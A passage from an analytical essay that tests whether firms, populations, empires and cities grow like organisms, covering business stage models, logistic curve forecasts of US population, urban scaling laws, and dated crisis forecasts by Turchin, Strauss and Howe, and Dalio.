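This account is attractive because it explains why the phases come in this order, and many people who have worked in a growing company will recognise it. Greiner wrote that whether readers found the model "obvious and natural" was a useful test of its validity. He later acknowledged that his sample was small, drawn mostly from secondary data and largely limited to industrial and consumer-goods companies.

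Levie and Lichtenstein (2010), in *A terminal assessment of stages theory*, collected every stage model of business growth they could find from 1962 to 2006. Of the 104 they found, 50 were supposed to apply to any firm. Most of those 50 had three to five stages, and the rest had six to eleven. The number of models kept rising, from 11 in 1970 to 35 in 1980 and 68 in 1990, whereas we would expect researchers gradually to agree if they were discovering real stages. By their count, 44% of the models had no theoretical connection to any other.

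Some stage models had weak foundations. One influential model drew its stages partly from Rostow and partly from four large American companies. The paper proposing another model quoted the writer John W. Gardner as saying that organisations, like people and plants, have a life cycle. It left out his next sentences, in which he said that the cycle was not "even approximately predictable" and that organisations can renew themselves.

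Theorists disagree about the stages firms go through, but one of the 104 models might still be right, so Levie and Lichtenstein also reviewed attempts to test the models.

| Firms studied | Result |
|---|---|
| Companies in minicomputers, cement, airlines and glass | Most successful ones were transformed in crises, but in no common sequence |
| 36 firms followed over time | A limited number of forms, in no fixed order |
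| 32 young Italian software firms | Seven forms, in no set order |
| 93 high-technology firms over ten years | Fewer than a third grew as a life-cycle model predicts |
| High-potential companies, tested on five stages | Nearly 40% did not follow the model |
| 645 small firms | Even two stages predicted their problems poorly |

The first result gives Greiner some support, because successful firms did often change in a crisis. But it leaves out firms that failed to get through their crises, so it does not show that a crisis is usually a step towards maturity.

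The reviewers count the fifth result against stage models. It does show that companies don't always follow the predicted order, but it is also some evidence that they tend to. Slightly more than 60% of these companies followed the model, whereas a firm leaving one of five stages would enter the predicted one only a quarter of the time if it were equally likely to enter any of the other four. The strength of this evidence depends on how many moves each company had made, because a company that had moved only once had only one chance to depart from the order.

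Reducing the number of stages makes a model easier to confirm. A firm that passed through five stages in random order would match the predicted order once in 120 times, but with two stages it would match half the time. When two researchers reanalysed the data on the 36 firms using fewer stages, the fit improved, as we would expect even if the order meant little. Models most commonly define stages by features such as formal systems, organisational structure, and growth in sales and staff. If a model defines a late stage partly by the size of the firm, growing firms will reach it late by definition.

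Levie and Lichtenstein keep one part of the theory, the idea that a firm tends to work in a recognisable way for some time and then change to another, sometimes abruptly. They drop the fixed number of stages and the idea that an inner programme sets their order. This agrees with Penrose's objection that firms inherit no such programme.

### What an order of prerequisites can predict

The difference between polities and firms makes sense if stages are ordered in Dunning's sense, where an earlier stage makes a later one possible but does not necessarily lead to it. A king cannot appoint provincial governors until he has provinces. Companies have fewer constraints of this kind, because their founders can hire an experienced manager on the first day, copy another firm's procedures, or sell the business before it needs such a manager or procedures.

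Suppose that only farming societies can form states, and that each has a 5% chance of doing so in any century. Farming would then always come before the state, but after a thousand years about 60% of farming societies (0.95¹⁰) would still have no state. Someone who knew the order could say that a farming society might form a state next, but would usually be wrong to predict that it would do so within a thousand years. For the same reason, nobody can infer from an order of stages alone that the world's present crises will lead to maturity.

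The studies of polities show that societies can lose what they have gained, but ageing would also need separate evidence. In the models that Currie and colleagues compared, a society's chance of dropping a level depends on the level it has reached, not on how long it has been there. To look for ageing, researchers would need to know when each society reached its level, but a language tree with only present-day societies at its tips does not record those dates.

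## Fitting biological growth curves to societies

Knowing the order of a society's stages doesn't tell us when each will begin, but a growth curve could. If a society grew like yeast in a flask, we could use measurements of its early growth to calculate when it would begin to slow and the size at which it would stop. Researchers have tried this with nations and empires, mostly using the logistic curve, which is S-shaped, rising almost exponentially at first and then levelling off at a ceiling.

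### The logistic equation

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the equation in 1838. Malthus had argued that a population with plenty of room grows in proportion to its size. Verhulst added a brake that gets stronger as the population fills the available space:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

Here *N* is the population, *r* is its growth rate when it has unlimited room, and *K* is the ceiling. While *N* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. When *N* reaches *K*, the bracket is 0 and growth stops. A population that starts at *N*₀ has this size at time *t*:

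*N*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + ((*K* − *N*₀)/*N*₀) e^(−*rt*))

The turning point comes at half the ceiling, after ln((*K* − *N*₀)/*N*₀)/*r* years.

Verhulst assumed that the percentage growth rate falls in a straight line as the population rises. He had no evidence for this particular relationship. He wrote that one could make "an infinite number of hypotheses" about how growth slows, and he chose the simplest (translated by Shulman, 1997, in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*).

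The equation works well for some laboratory populations. In 1913 Tor Carlson measured yeast every hour in a closed vessel. It grew from about 10 units to 660 in 18 hours and then almost stopped. The University of Idaho's *WLF 448*, a set of ecology course notes, reports good fits for yeast, protozoa, and the fruit flies that the American biologist Raymond Pearl bred in the 1920s. In these experiments, the container has a fixed size, the experimenter controls the food, and nothing migrates in or out. The experimenter can also wait until growth stops and measure the ceiling instead of guessing it.

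### Pearl and Reed's forecast for the United States

In 1920 Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed arrived at the same equation without knowing of Verhulst's work. They assumed that a population in a limited area grows at a rate proportional to both its size and the land's unused capacity to support more people. A thinly settled country has plenty of unused capacity, so its people have large families and encourage friends abroad to join them. Both tendencies weaken as the land fills up.

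They fitted the curve to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910. With *N* in millions and *t* in years since 1780, the result was

*N* = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32e^(−0.03133*t*))

The ceiling was 197.27 million, and the turning point came in 1914, four years after the last census they used. Twenty years after the forecast, *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) compared it with three new censuses. The first three rows of this table give that comparison, and the other rows extend it.

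| Year | Forecast from the 1920 curve (millions) | Actual population (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 105.7 | +1.6% |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 | −0.3% |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.4 | +3.7% |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 150.7 | −1.3% |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 203.2 | −17% |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 281.4 | −34% |
| 2025 | 191.3 | 341.8 | −44% |

The forecast stayed accurate for forty years, longer than most forecasts about societies, but then failed completely. The population passed 200 million in 1968, according to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up* (2015), and the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) put it at 341.8 million in July 2025. Alaska and Hawaii, which the original figures left out, account for only about 2 million of that total.

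At first, adding more data made the forecast worse. In 1940 Pearl and his co-authors fitted a second curve to all the counts up to that year, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million. They said the 1950 census might show whether growth had really changed. In 1950 the old curve was too low by 1.3% and the new one by 4.6%. Births and immigration had fallen temporarily during the Depression, and the new curve was fitted as if this slump meant the country was filling up.

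Pearl and colleagues had always said that the forecast would hold only without a "serious or cataclysmic alteration" in natural, economic or social conditions. They were right to state a condition, but it was too vague to check. They saw no sign of such a change in the censuses of 1920 and 1930, although the country had fought a world war and Congress had sharply restricted immigration. They were judging whether conditions had changed by whether the curve still fitted, so any failure of the curve could be taken as evidence that conditions had changed.

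Some contemporaries objected to the whole approach. The economist A. B. Wolfe argued in 1927 that human populations do not follow a biological law, because economic and social conditions affect their growth. The statistician Udny Yule admired Pearl and Reed's work, but pointed out that the logistic curve has to slow down the same way it sped up, and that only experience could show whether populations do this. Egerton's *History of Ecological Sciences, Part 55* recounts that the Harvard physicist Edwin Wilson also became a critic. Pearl and Reed had themselves accepted that fitting a curve to past counts cannot demonstrate the law behind them.

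### Why early growth hides the ceiling

Suppose two populations both start at 1 and grow at 3% a year. One has a ceiling of 100, and the other a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.48 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| 150 | 47.6 | 82.7 | 90.0 |
| 200 | 80.3 | 288 | 403 |

After 50 years the first two populations differ by only 3%, but one reaches its turning point near year 153 and the other near year 230. In practice they would be even harder to tell apart, because a researcher would also have to estimate the growth rate. If the population with the lower ceiling grew at 3.06% instead of 3%, the two would stay within 0.6% of each other for the whole 50 years, a gap too small to detect in most historical records.

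The same problem affected the American forecast. Pearl and Reed's curve passes exactly through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910. If *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are three counts at equal intervals, the ceiling of the logistic curve through them is

*K* = (*y*₂²(*y*₁ + *y*₃) − 2*y*₁*y*₂*y*₃) / (*y*₂² − *y*₁*y*₃)

In exponential growth, *y*₂² equals *y*₁*y*₃, so the denominator is zero. In early growth it is close to zero, so a small error in one count can change the ceiling greatly. The censuses of 1790, 1820 and 1850 give a ceiling of 431 million. An 1820 count 1% higher would have lowered the ceiling to 219 million, and a count 1% lower would have given no ceiling.

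We can use the formula to calculate what Pearl and Reed would have forecast at other dates. Each row uses the 1790 census, the latest census at the time and the one halfway between them.

| Latest census | Ceiling (millions) | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 431 | 1944 |
| 1870 | 223 | 1921 |
| 1890 | 251 | 1926 |
| 1910 | 197 | 1914 |
| 1930 | 188 | 1910 |
| 1950 | 206 | 1918 |
| 1970 | 257 | 1926 |
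| 1990 | 294 | 1933 |
| 2010 | 355 | 1945 |

A curve through three points is a crude fit, but the ceiling has risen with every row since 1930. The estimated date of the turning point has moved by 35 years and still has not settled, even though it is now in the past. This counts against the claim that a society's turning point can be seen in advance.

### Other curves fit as well

The mathematician William Feller challenged the evidence for the logistic curve in 1940. He took S-shaped experimental data and fitted several S-shaped formulas picked at random. According to Winley's *An Investigation of the Logistic Model of Population Growth* (2011), the logistic curve fitted worse than any of the others. Feller concluded that a good fit adds no significant support to the logistic equation beyond the plausibility of the reasoning behind it.

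Many other S-shaped formulas also have three constants, so they can fit most data of this kind. One is the Gompertz curve, which grows fastest at about 37% of its ceiling instead of at half. Winsor, in *The Gompertz curve as a growth curve*, saw no particular reason to expect it to fit a wider range of data than other S-shaped curves with three constants. Wolfram's *Comparison of Six Sigmoid Growth Curve Models* finds that most of the six models it compares are interchangeable.

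The choice between a logistic and a Gompertz curve hardly matters for describing past data, but it matters a great deal for forecasting. A Gompertz curve through the US censuses of 1790, 1850 and 1910 comes within 5% of every count in between, and a logistic curve comes within about 3%. But the logistic ceiling is 197 million, whereas the Gompertz ceiling is about 10.9 billion, more than the present population of the world. The actual US population in 2025 was above the logistic ceiling and below the Gompertz forecast of 578 million.

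Verhulst had met this problem with Belgium. His first equation gave the country a maximum population of 6.6 million, and a modified version gave 9.4 million, though both matched past population figures. Belgium now has more than 11 million people. A researcher who chooses a logistic curve assumes that there is an upper limit, as *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) points out. The data then determine only where that limit is.

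In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the opposite, that the Earth's capacity grows with its population because more people produce more inventions. Their equation also fitted past population figures, and it gave an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. The exact date was a joke, and about 8.3 billion people were alive when it passed last month.

### Turning points in epidemics

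Better data may not solve the problem. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied epidemics, which researchers can count daily. They tested whether anyone could forecast the peak in active cases while cases were still rising. This peak comes shortly after the turning point in the total number of people infected.

In their model, people can catch the virus, recover or die, and susceptible people can enter and leave lockdown. They fitted it to Spain's figures up to 29 March 2020. The fit was good, but it did not settle whether the epidemic would peak under the lockdown. The lockdown brought the epidemic to a peak in 26% of the possible outcomes and only slowed the spread in the other 74%. Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March, and cases peaked around 18 April.

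The researchers then created artificial data with no errors or gaps, using settings under which the lockdown would fail to stop the spread. When they fitted the model to the growing phase, it still gave a wide range of futures, including a 3% chance that the lockdown would succeed. Small differences in the estimated rates led to exponentially growing differences in the forecasts, and adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

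They also found that slowing growth does not always mean a peak is coming. With the settings in that test, cases at first double every 1.7 days. Lockdown then slows this to a lower exponential rate, with cases doubling about every 31 days until the virus runs short of people to infect. Castro and colleagues point out that a logistic or Gompertz curve cannot represent this outcome, because once growth slows on these curves, it always goes on to stop.

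### Whether the world economy has turned

Anyone who says that the world economy is at or past its turning point faces both problems. Yule proposed checking the percentage growth rate, which falls from the start on a logistic curve. A population whose percentage growth keeps rising is therefore not following one. The world economy grew by well under 1% a year in 1700 and by about 5% a year in the 1960s, so a single logistic curve cannot describe the whole period.

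Yule allowed that a society might move from one curve to another, as when a farming country builds factories. That may be what happened, but the possibility weakens any forecast, because a society that has moved to a curve with a higher ceiling once might do so again.

We could start the curve in the 1960s instead. The world economy grew by about 5% a year in the mid-1960s and by about 3% in the mid-2010s, when it was about five times as large. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in a straight line as size increases. If the economy of the mid-1960s is 1 unit, the rate fell by two percentage points as the economy grew from 1 unit to 5, or half a point per unit, so it would reach zero at 11 units. The turning point would be at half that size, 5.5 units, which the economy reached before 2020.

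This evidence that the turn has come depends on the starting date. Growth was already about 3% a year in the 1980s, so a curve that starts then has a flat growth rate, no visible ceiling and no turning point. The unusually fast growth of the 1960s may have been the start of a logistic curve, or a boom while Europe and Japan rebuilt and caught up.

The amount added each year is a more direct measure, because on a logistic curve it is greatest at the turning point. An economy of 1 unit growing at 5% adds 0.05 units a year, while an economy of 5 units growing at 3% adds 0.15, so the yearly addition in the mid-2010s was still far above its 1960s level. If it shrank for a decade or two, the turning point would seem to have come, but a single bad decade could also be a slump like the one that misled Pearl and his co-authors. The same uncertainty applies to Henshaw's S-curve.

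### Growth curves for empires

Supporters of the logistic curve think it applies far beyond biology. *American society keeps a lid on the number of deaths from guns* (2024) starts with rabbits in a fenced field and extends the curve to anything that grows by competition in a limited space, including products, technologies and crime. A section of *Forecasting* (2020), a large survey of forecasting methods, calls the curve a natural law of growth in competition. It also divides the curve into seasons, as Oswald Spengler did with cultures, and says that businesses should avoid change in summer, when things are working well.

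These methods are most useful when the ceiling is known from the start. The share of households with a telephone cannot exceed 100%, so a forecaster only has to estimate how fast it will get there. Forecasters have no such ceiling for the size of an empire or an economy.

In *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires*, Marchetti and Ausubel fit logistic curves to the territory of 20 empires, using many of Taagepera's figures. They compare an empire's growth with that of a sunflower, which in their example reaches its turning point after 50 days and approaches a height of 261 centimetres. They conclude that automatic mechanisms control an empire's expansion much more than the whims of Genghis Khan or Napoleon do.

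Their first case is the Persian Empire, which they calculate took 65 years to grow from 10% to 90% of its full size, with a turning point in 546 BC. If we assume a ceiling of 5.4 million square kilometres, the curve comes within about 8% of all six figures from 580 to 480 BC. This is a good fit, but a curve with three constants can usually come close to six rising figures. By 390 BC the empire had shrunk to 3.6 million square kilometres, and in 330 BC it disappeared. A logistic curve never falls, so it describes at most the first half of an empire's history. Many of the long-lived empires in Ciliberti's data also shrank before they ended.

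To explain the ceiling, Marchetti and Ausubel argue that an empire stops growing when its edge is about 14 days' travel from the capital, because subjects have to renew their submission every month. They trace this to the human menstrual cycle, and say that testosterone and progesterone drive empires. The biology is speculative, but the travel-time rule could be more useful than the curves because it would let a historian calculate the ceiling without them.

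The rule fits the evidence poorly as it stands. Spain and Britain ruled lands that were months away by sail, and both are among the 20 empires. Marchetti and Ausubel reply that these empires appointed viceroys to govern on the spot, which they call a weak and dangerous solution, though it lasted for centuries in Spanish America. In Persia, by their account, relays of horsemen covered 500 kilometres a day, or 7,000 in two weeks, more than twice the distance from the capital at Susa to the farthest part of the empire. To test the rule properly, a historian would need to calculate each empire's greatest possible size from the speed of its messengers before looking at a map.

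### How animals and cities scale

Researchers who study scaling compare organisms and societies more directly. They measure how a quantity changes with size, *N*, and express the result as an exponent, *β*, so that the quantity is proportional to *N*^*β*. If *β* is 1, doubling the size doubles the quantity. The quantity rises more slowly than size if *β* is below 1 and faster if it is above 1.

In 1932 the biologist Max Kleiber found that an animal's metabolism, the rate at which it uses energy, rises roughly as its mass to the power of 3/4. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another therefore uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. In 2001 the physicist Geoffrey West and two biologists, James Brown and Brian Enquist, used this result to explain why animals stop growing. An animal's energy supply rises as *m*^(3/4), where *m* is its mass, but the cost of maintaining its cells rises in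 proportion to *m*. It can use only the difference to grow:

d*m*/d*t* = *am*^(3/4) − *bm*

As the animal gets bigger, maintenance takes a larger share of the supply, until nothing remains for growth at *m* = (*a*/*b*)⁴. The turning point is at (3/4)⁴, or about 32%, of this final mass. In this theory, even animals do not follow a logistic curve, whose turning point is at 50%.

Luís Bettencourt, West and colleagues applied the same reasoning to cities in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007). They found that some parts of a city scale like parts of an animal. The number of petrol stations in American cities had an exponent of 0.77, so a city with twice the population needed only about 70% more of them. Household needs such as water and housing had exponents close to 1. But total wages had an exponent of 1.12 and new patents 1.27, so doubling the population implies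 about 9% higher wages and 21% more patents per person. Serious crime and new AIDS cases also rose faster than population. The researchers attributed these faster increases to the greater number of contacts between people in a large city.

They then put a general exponent into the growth equation:

d*N*/d*t* = *aN*^*β* − *bN*

Dividing by *N* gives the percentage growth rate, *aN*^(*β* − 1) − *b*. As *N* increases, this rate falls if *β* is below 1, stays constant if *β* is 1, and rises if *β* is above 1. The table uses *a* = 0.04 and *b* = 0.01, so growth starts at 3% a year in every case.

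| Exponent | Growth at size 1 | Growth at size 81 | Growth at size 256 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3% | 0.3% | 0% | Stops at 256 |
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% | Exponential growth |
| 1.15 | 3% | 6.7% | 8.2% | Infinite size after 192 years |

A city with an exponent above 1 therefore has no built-in limit on its growth. It cannot become infinitely large, and Bettencourt and his colleagues argued that it will run into a crisis unless innovation changes the conditions of growth. After each innovation the city grows faster, so it needs the next one sooner. The theory includes recurring crises, but they do not lead to maturity, so it would be a poor basis for calling a crisis "growing pains".

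Later researchers disputed the exponents. Elsa Arcaute and colleagues (2015) drew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in thousands of ways, using population density and commuting. Most exponents changed with the boundaries, and many were close to 1. Rémi Louf and Marc Barthelemy (2014) found that large American cities appeared to emit either more or less carbon dioxide from transport per person than small ones, depending on the boundaries used. Jorge Leitão and colleagues (2016) tested 15 datasets and found that the evidence for an exponent other than 1 depended heavily on how they modelled the variation between cities.

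Defenders of Bettencourt's model can reply that some boundaries are better than others. If a city produces more because its people meet one another, its boundary should include the commuters who work there. Researchers could adopt this reasonable rule before they measure anything. The dispute over biological exponents matters less than the one over city boundaries, because growth stops whether metabolism scales with an exponent of 3/4 or, as some biologists think, nearer to 2/3. For wages, an exponent of 1.12 produces accelerating growth, 1 produces ordinary exponential growth, and a figure slightly below 1 produces a ceiling.

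To derive their growth equation, Bettencourt and his colleagues compared cities of different sizes at about the same time, then used the result to describe how a single city would grow. Nisbet criticised Parsons for a similar inference. Jules Depersin and Barthelemy (2018) tested this inference with traffic delays in about a hundred American cities over three decades, and found that individual cities did not follow the curve that linked small cities to large ones. Delays depended on each city's history as well as its size. Scaling research has found a real likeness between animals and the physical networks of cities, but has not shown that cities grow as animals do.

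### What a finite planet implies

One argument for a ceiling on growth doesn't depend on fitting a curve. The Earth has a limited area and receives a limited amount of sunlight, so population and energy use cannot grow exponentially for ever. This argument is sound, and Naudé's waste-heat calculation quantifies the limit. The argument applies less directly to GDP, because people can pay more for better medicine or software without using more energy, though nobody has shown how far GDP can grow this way.

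Yule saw the weakness of such an argument in 1925, when he discussed Malthus's warning about food. In a passage that Shulman reprints, he wrote that the warning proves only that a population in a confined area does not increase exponentially without end. It does not show what shape the growth takes instead.

It does not give a date either. In exponential growth, a limit ten times higher is reached ln(10)/*r* years later. At 3% growth this is 77 years, the same as the gap between the two turning points in the earlier example. In 1995 the mathematician Joel Cohen collected dozens of estimates of how many people the Earth can support, and Nautilus reports that they ranged from less than 1 billion to more than 1 trillion. If population grew at 1% a year, a thousandfold difference would move the date by about 690 years. Cohen also argued that the limit changes, because people invent new resources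 and destroy old ones.

Nor does a limit determine how growth will end. Suppose that a population has a ceiling of 100 but responds to crowding only once in each generation, so that

*N*(next) = *N* + *rN*(1 − *N*/100)

With *r* = 2.3 and a start at 50, the population rises to 107.5, falls to 89, rises to 112, and then falls to 82. It keeps swinging above and below the ceiling because it reacts too late. With *r* = 0.5 it would settle smoothly at 100.

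Living populations also stop growing in different ways. In *Why I don't like logistic equation*, Uchmański (2026) models insect larvae that compete for food, where only those that eat enough can mature and lay eggs. He counts the insects at intervals instead of using an equation to set their total. Some of his populations level off much like a logistic curve, some oscillate, and some die out, depending on how the food supply changes and how much the insects differ from one another. We would need the equivalent information about people and their resources to know whether the world economy will settle at its limit, oscillate around it or collapse.

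## Forecasts and warning signs of crisis

Researchers can adjust a theory to fit the past, so a published forecast with a date is a stricter test. Several writers have forecast a great crisis in the present period, and some of the dates they gave have now arrived.

### Rules for a fair forecast

A forecast needs four things before anyone can judge it properly:

- a date by which the event must happen
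- an outcome that other people can measure, such as the number of riots in a named database
- a base rate, which is how often such events happen anyway
- a rival forecast to beat, which can be as simple as "the present trend will continue"

It should also state any conditions, since a warning can change what people do.

How strongly a correct forecast supports a theory depends on the base rate, which is how often the predicted event happens anyway. Suppose a theory gives a 90% chance that unrest will rise in the next decade, and unrest rises in half of all decades. A correct forecast then multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If the theory had instead given a 90% chance of a tenfold rise, and such rises happened in only one decade in twenty, a correct forecast would have multiplied the odds by 18. Vague forecasts are therefore weaker evidence when they succeed, because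 they are easier to get right.

New Security Beat describes a forecast about democracy that had two of these features. The forecaster predicted whether a country would be rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free, using records from 1972 to 2010 to calculate how often countries with younger and older populations had each rating. The forecast depended on the age of a country's people, which anyone can measure, and not on the age of its state.

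### Turchin's theory of political stress

Peter Turchin based his forecast on structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone had developed to explain revolutions in early modern states. In this theory, a surplus of workers holds down wages. Employers and landowners gain, so more people become rich or ambitious enough to want elite positions, but the number of positions hardly grows. Some of those who miss out turn against the people in power and find followers among workers whose living standards have fallen. Meanwhile, the state gets into debt and loses the public's trust. Goldstone compared the process to an earthquake, because the pressure builds slowly and can be measured, but nobody can predict the event that releases it.

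Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, explain how they turned this into an index of political stress. They multiply three numbers:

*Ψ* = MMP × EMP × SFD

- MMP, the potential to mobilise the masses, is (1/*w*) × the share of people living in cities × the share aged 20 to 29. Here *w* is the typical wage divided by GDP per head.
- EMP, the potential to mobilise elites, is (1/*ε*) × (*e*/*s*). Here *ε* is the average elite income divided by GDP per head, *e* is the elite's share of the population, and *s* is the number of government posts per head.
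- SFD, the state's fiscal distress, is public debt divided by GDP × the share of people who distrust the government.

Because the three numbers multiply, a rise of 25% in each almost doubles the index (1.25³ ≈ 1.95).

Turchin and Korotayev did not count the elites directly. They calculated both the number of elites and their income from wages. In their model, the elite grows whenever *w* is below a threshold *w*₀:

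d*e*/d*t* = *μ*₀(*w*₀ − *w*)/*w*

where *μ*₀ sets the pace. Elites share whatever workers do not receive, so *ε* = (1 − *λw*)/*e*, where *λ* is the share of the population in the labour force. Putting this into the formula for EMP gives

EMP = *e*²/(*s*(1 − *λw*))

At a given wage, doubling the number of elites quadruples this part of the index. Falling wages raise the index directly through MMP, and later by increasing the number of elites.

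### The 2010 forecast and its assessment

In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Turchin wrote that the United States and western Europe would probably go through "a period of growing instability" over the next ten years. In 2020, he and Korotayev checked the forecast against a database of political events in many countries. They counted riots, defined as violent clashes involving more than 100 people, and peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100.

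In the United States, demonstrations and riots both became about ten times as frequent after 2010. Demonstrations outnumbered riots by five to one, whereas riots had dominated the unrest of the late 1960s. The pattern in Britain was similar, and unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain. The data ended in 2018, and the researchers finished their analysis in January 2020, before the pandemic and the protests over the death of George Floyd.

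Turchin's forecast included a date, and it was more accurate than extending the existing trend. Violent unrest had been falling for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, and in 2011 the psychologist Steven Pinker published a long book on the decline of violence. Turchin deserves credit for expecting unrest to rise instead.

By 2010, the counts of riots and demonstrations were so low that they had little room to fall, and a forecaster who simply expected them to return to their long-run average would also have predicted a rise. Turchin specified neither a measure nor the size of the rise in his forecast, so he deserves less credit than someone who had forecast a tenfold increase. He published the details of the American model only in 2013, and the British model appeared in 2017.

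The assessment also relies on one database for the crucial years. Turchin and Korotayev compared its American riot counts with those in an independent collection and found similar broad trends, but the comparison stops in 2010. If newspapers later became more likely to report small protests, some of the increase would come from that change in reporting.

The similarity between countries raises another doubt. Before 2010, unrest peaked at different times in the five countries, but afterwards it rose in all of them at about the same time. A shared cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of social media, would explain this more simply than pressures that happened to build up separately in each country. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that their cases are not independent, because the modern world is closely connected.

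The 2020 assessment explains that the forecast covered the whole decade, not a particular year, but Orlandi and Turchin (2025), in *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan*, describe it as a successful forecast of an outbreak "in 2020". Turchin had some basis for that year, because he had also found a shorter, fifty-year cycle of American violence, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. But he and Korotayev left this cycle out of the stress index, so a peak in 2020 would support that cycle more than the theory of wages and elites.

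### Whether the theory explains the unrest

Georgescu (2023), in *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, tested whether the unrest had the causes Turchin proposed. She replaced his calculated elite figures with measured American household incomes. In Turchin's model, elite income peaks around 1987 and then falls steeply as more people compete for a share, but the measured income of the richest fifth of households kept rising. With the household figures, the index stayed flat instead of climbing after 2010.

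She also questioned why wages had lagged behind the economy. In the research she reviewed, automation accounted for 63% of the differences in wage changes between groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016, and the supply of labour for only about 11%. Finally, she tested how well wages, public debt, distrust and the share of young adults accounted for the yearly number of demonstrations, and found that together they explained about 18% of the variation. She had to leave out the elite figures because they almost duplicated the wage figures.

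Georgescu's measures have weaknesses too. Turchin's theory is about people who want elite positions and cannot get them, and the income of the top fifth is a poor measure of this group. A well-paid lawyer may still resent failing to win a seat in Congress. Georgescu also used law students as a measure, but figures for their later pay were available only from 2006. Her results show that nobody has yet confirmed the growth of a frustrated elite with direct measurements, but they do not rule out that such an elite exists.

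She accepts that rising inequality may have contributed to the unrest, and that evidence from pre-industrial societies supports the theory. Turchin may therefore have predicted the unrest correctly while being partly wrong about its causes.

Of the 35 works on structural-demographic theory that Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos reviewed in November 2026, only two were meant to test it: Georgescu's study, and Turchin and Korotayev's assessment of their own theory's forecast. Sixteen others applied the theory to past or current cases. For example, Muñoz-Rodríguez, Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Squeezed from the top*, used it to explain Chile's 2019 uprising five years later.

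Turchin and Korotayev report that periods of unrest typically last 10 to 15 years, and argue that rising wages alone will not end one while too many people are still competing for elite positions. Evidence against the theory would be a lasting end to American unrest while wages, elite numbers, debt and distrust stayed as they are.

Even if the theory passed every test, it would not confirm the growth analogy, because it explains instability by the interaction of wages, elites, public finances and trust, without treating society as an organism. Turchin and Korotayev advise forecasters to measure these pressures rather than count the years since the last outbreak. A state can build up the pressures while it is young or relieve them through reform when it is old.

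### Strauss and Howe's four turnings

In *The Fourth Turning* (1997), William Strauss and Neil Howe based their forecast on dividing Anglo-American history into cycles of 80 to 100 years, about the length of a long human life. Each cycle has four "turnings" of roughly 20 years. In a High, institutions are strong and people conform. In an Awakening, the young rebel in the name of personal or spiritual freedom. In an Unraveling, institutions weaken. In a Crisis, people tear down the old order and build a new one. Another High then begins, so the stages repeat instead of ending in the society's death.

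Their explanation is that each turning shapes the children who grow up in it. Children who live through a Crisis become cautious adults, while those born after it take security for granted and later rebel. By the time the next Crisis is due, hardly anyone remembers the last one. This social cause could operate in a real society. But children are born every year, so the borders between generations are partly a matter of choice.

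Their past crises show how regular the cycle has been.

| Crisis | Dates | Length in years | Years since the previous crisis began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars of the Roses | 1459–1487 | 28 | |
| Spanish Armada | 1569–1594 | 25 | 110 |
| Glorious Revolution | 1675–1704 | 29 | 106 |
| American Revolution | 1773–1794 | 21 | 98 |
| American Civil War | 1860–1865 | 5 | 87 |
| Depression and Second World War | 1929–1946 | 17 | 69 |

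On this record, the next crisis could have begun at any time from 1998 to 2039, but Strauss and Howe expected it to begin around 2005, perhaps a few years earlier or later, reach its climax around 2020 and end around 2026.

Strauss died in 2007. In *The Fourth Turning Is Here* (2023), Howe dated the start of the crisis to the financial crash of 2008 and moved the later dates.

| Event | 1997 book | 1997 dates moved back to fit a start in 2008 | 2023 book |
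|---|---|---|---|
| Start | around 2005 | 2008 | 2008 |
| Climax | around 2020 | 2023 | around 2030 |
| End | around 2026 | 2029 | around 2033 |

The original forecast allowed for the crisis to start in 2008, but that three-year delay explains only three of the ten years by which the climax moved. By the 1997 timetable, the crisis should be ending in December 2026, and a period of confidence and strong institutions should be about to begin. Howe puts the climax several years after that, so by his own account the timetable was wrong.

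He can fairly reply that the theory never required crises to be the same length. The earlier ones lasted from 5 to 29 years, so a crisis that began in 2008 could end in any year from 2013 to 2037. This answers the objection, but it also means that the theory never gave good reason to expect the crisis to end in 2026.

The forecast of a start around 2005 is more impressive, since many Americans in 1997 expected peace and prosperity to last. Strauss and Howe also imagined possible triggers for the crisis, including a terrorist attack, a deadlock over the federal budget and a new virus that led to quarantines. All of these later happened in some form, though they had said that none was likely to happen exactly as described. But the United States has had a major war, a financial crash or a serious epidemic in nearly every twenty-year period of its history. The forecast would have been a fair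 test only if Strauss and Howe had said how severe an event must be to count, and what would have shown by 2010 that no crisis had begun.

### Dalio's Big Cycle

Ray Dalio, who founded the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, has a model closer to a full life cycle. In *Principles for Dealing with the Changing World Order* (2021), he described a "Big Cycle" in which great powers rise, reach a peak and decline. He divided a country's internal politics into six stages:

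1. New leaders take control after a conflict.
2. They build institutions and a working bureaucracy.
3. The country enjoys peace and prosperity.
4. Spending and debt become excessive, and the gap between rich and poor widens.
5. Public finances are bad and political conflict is intense.
6. Civil war or revolution breaks out.

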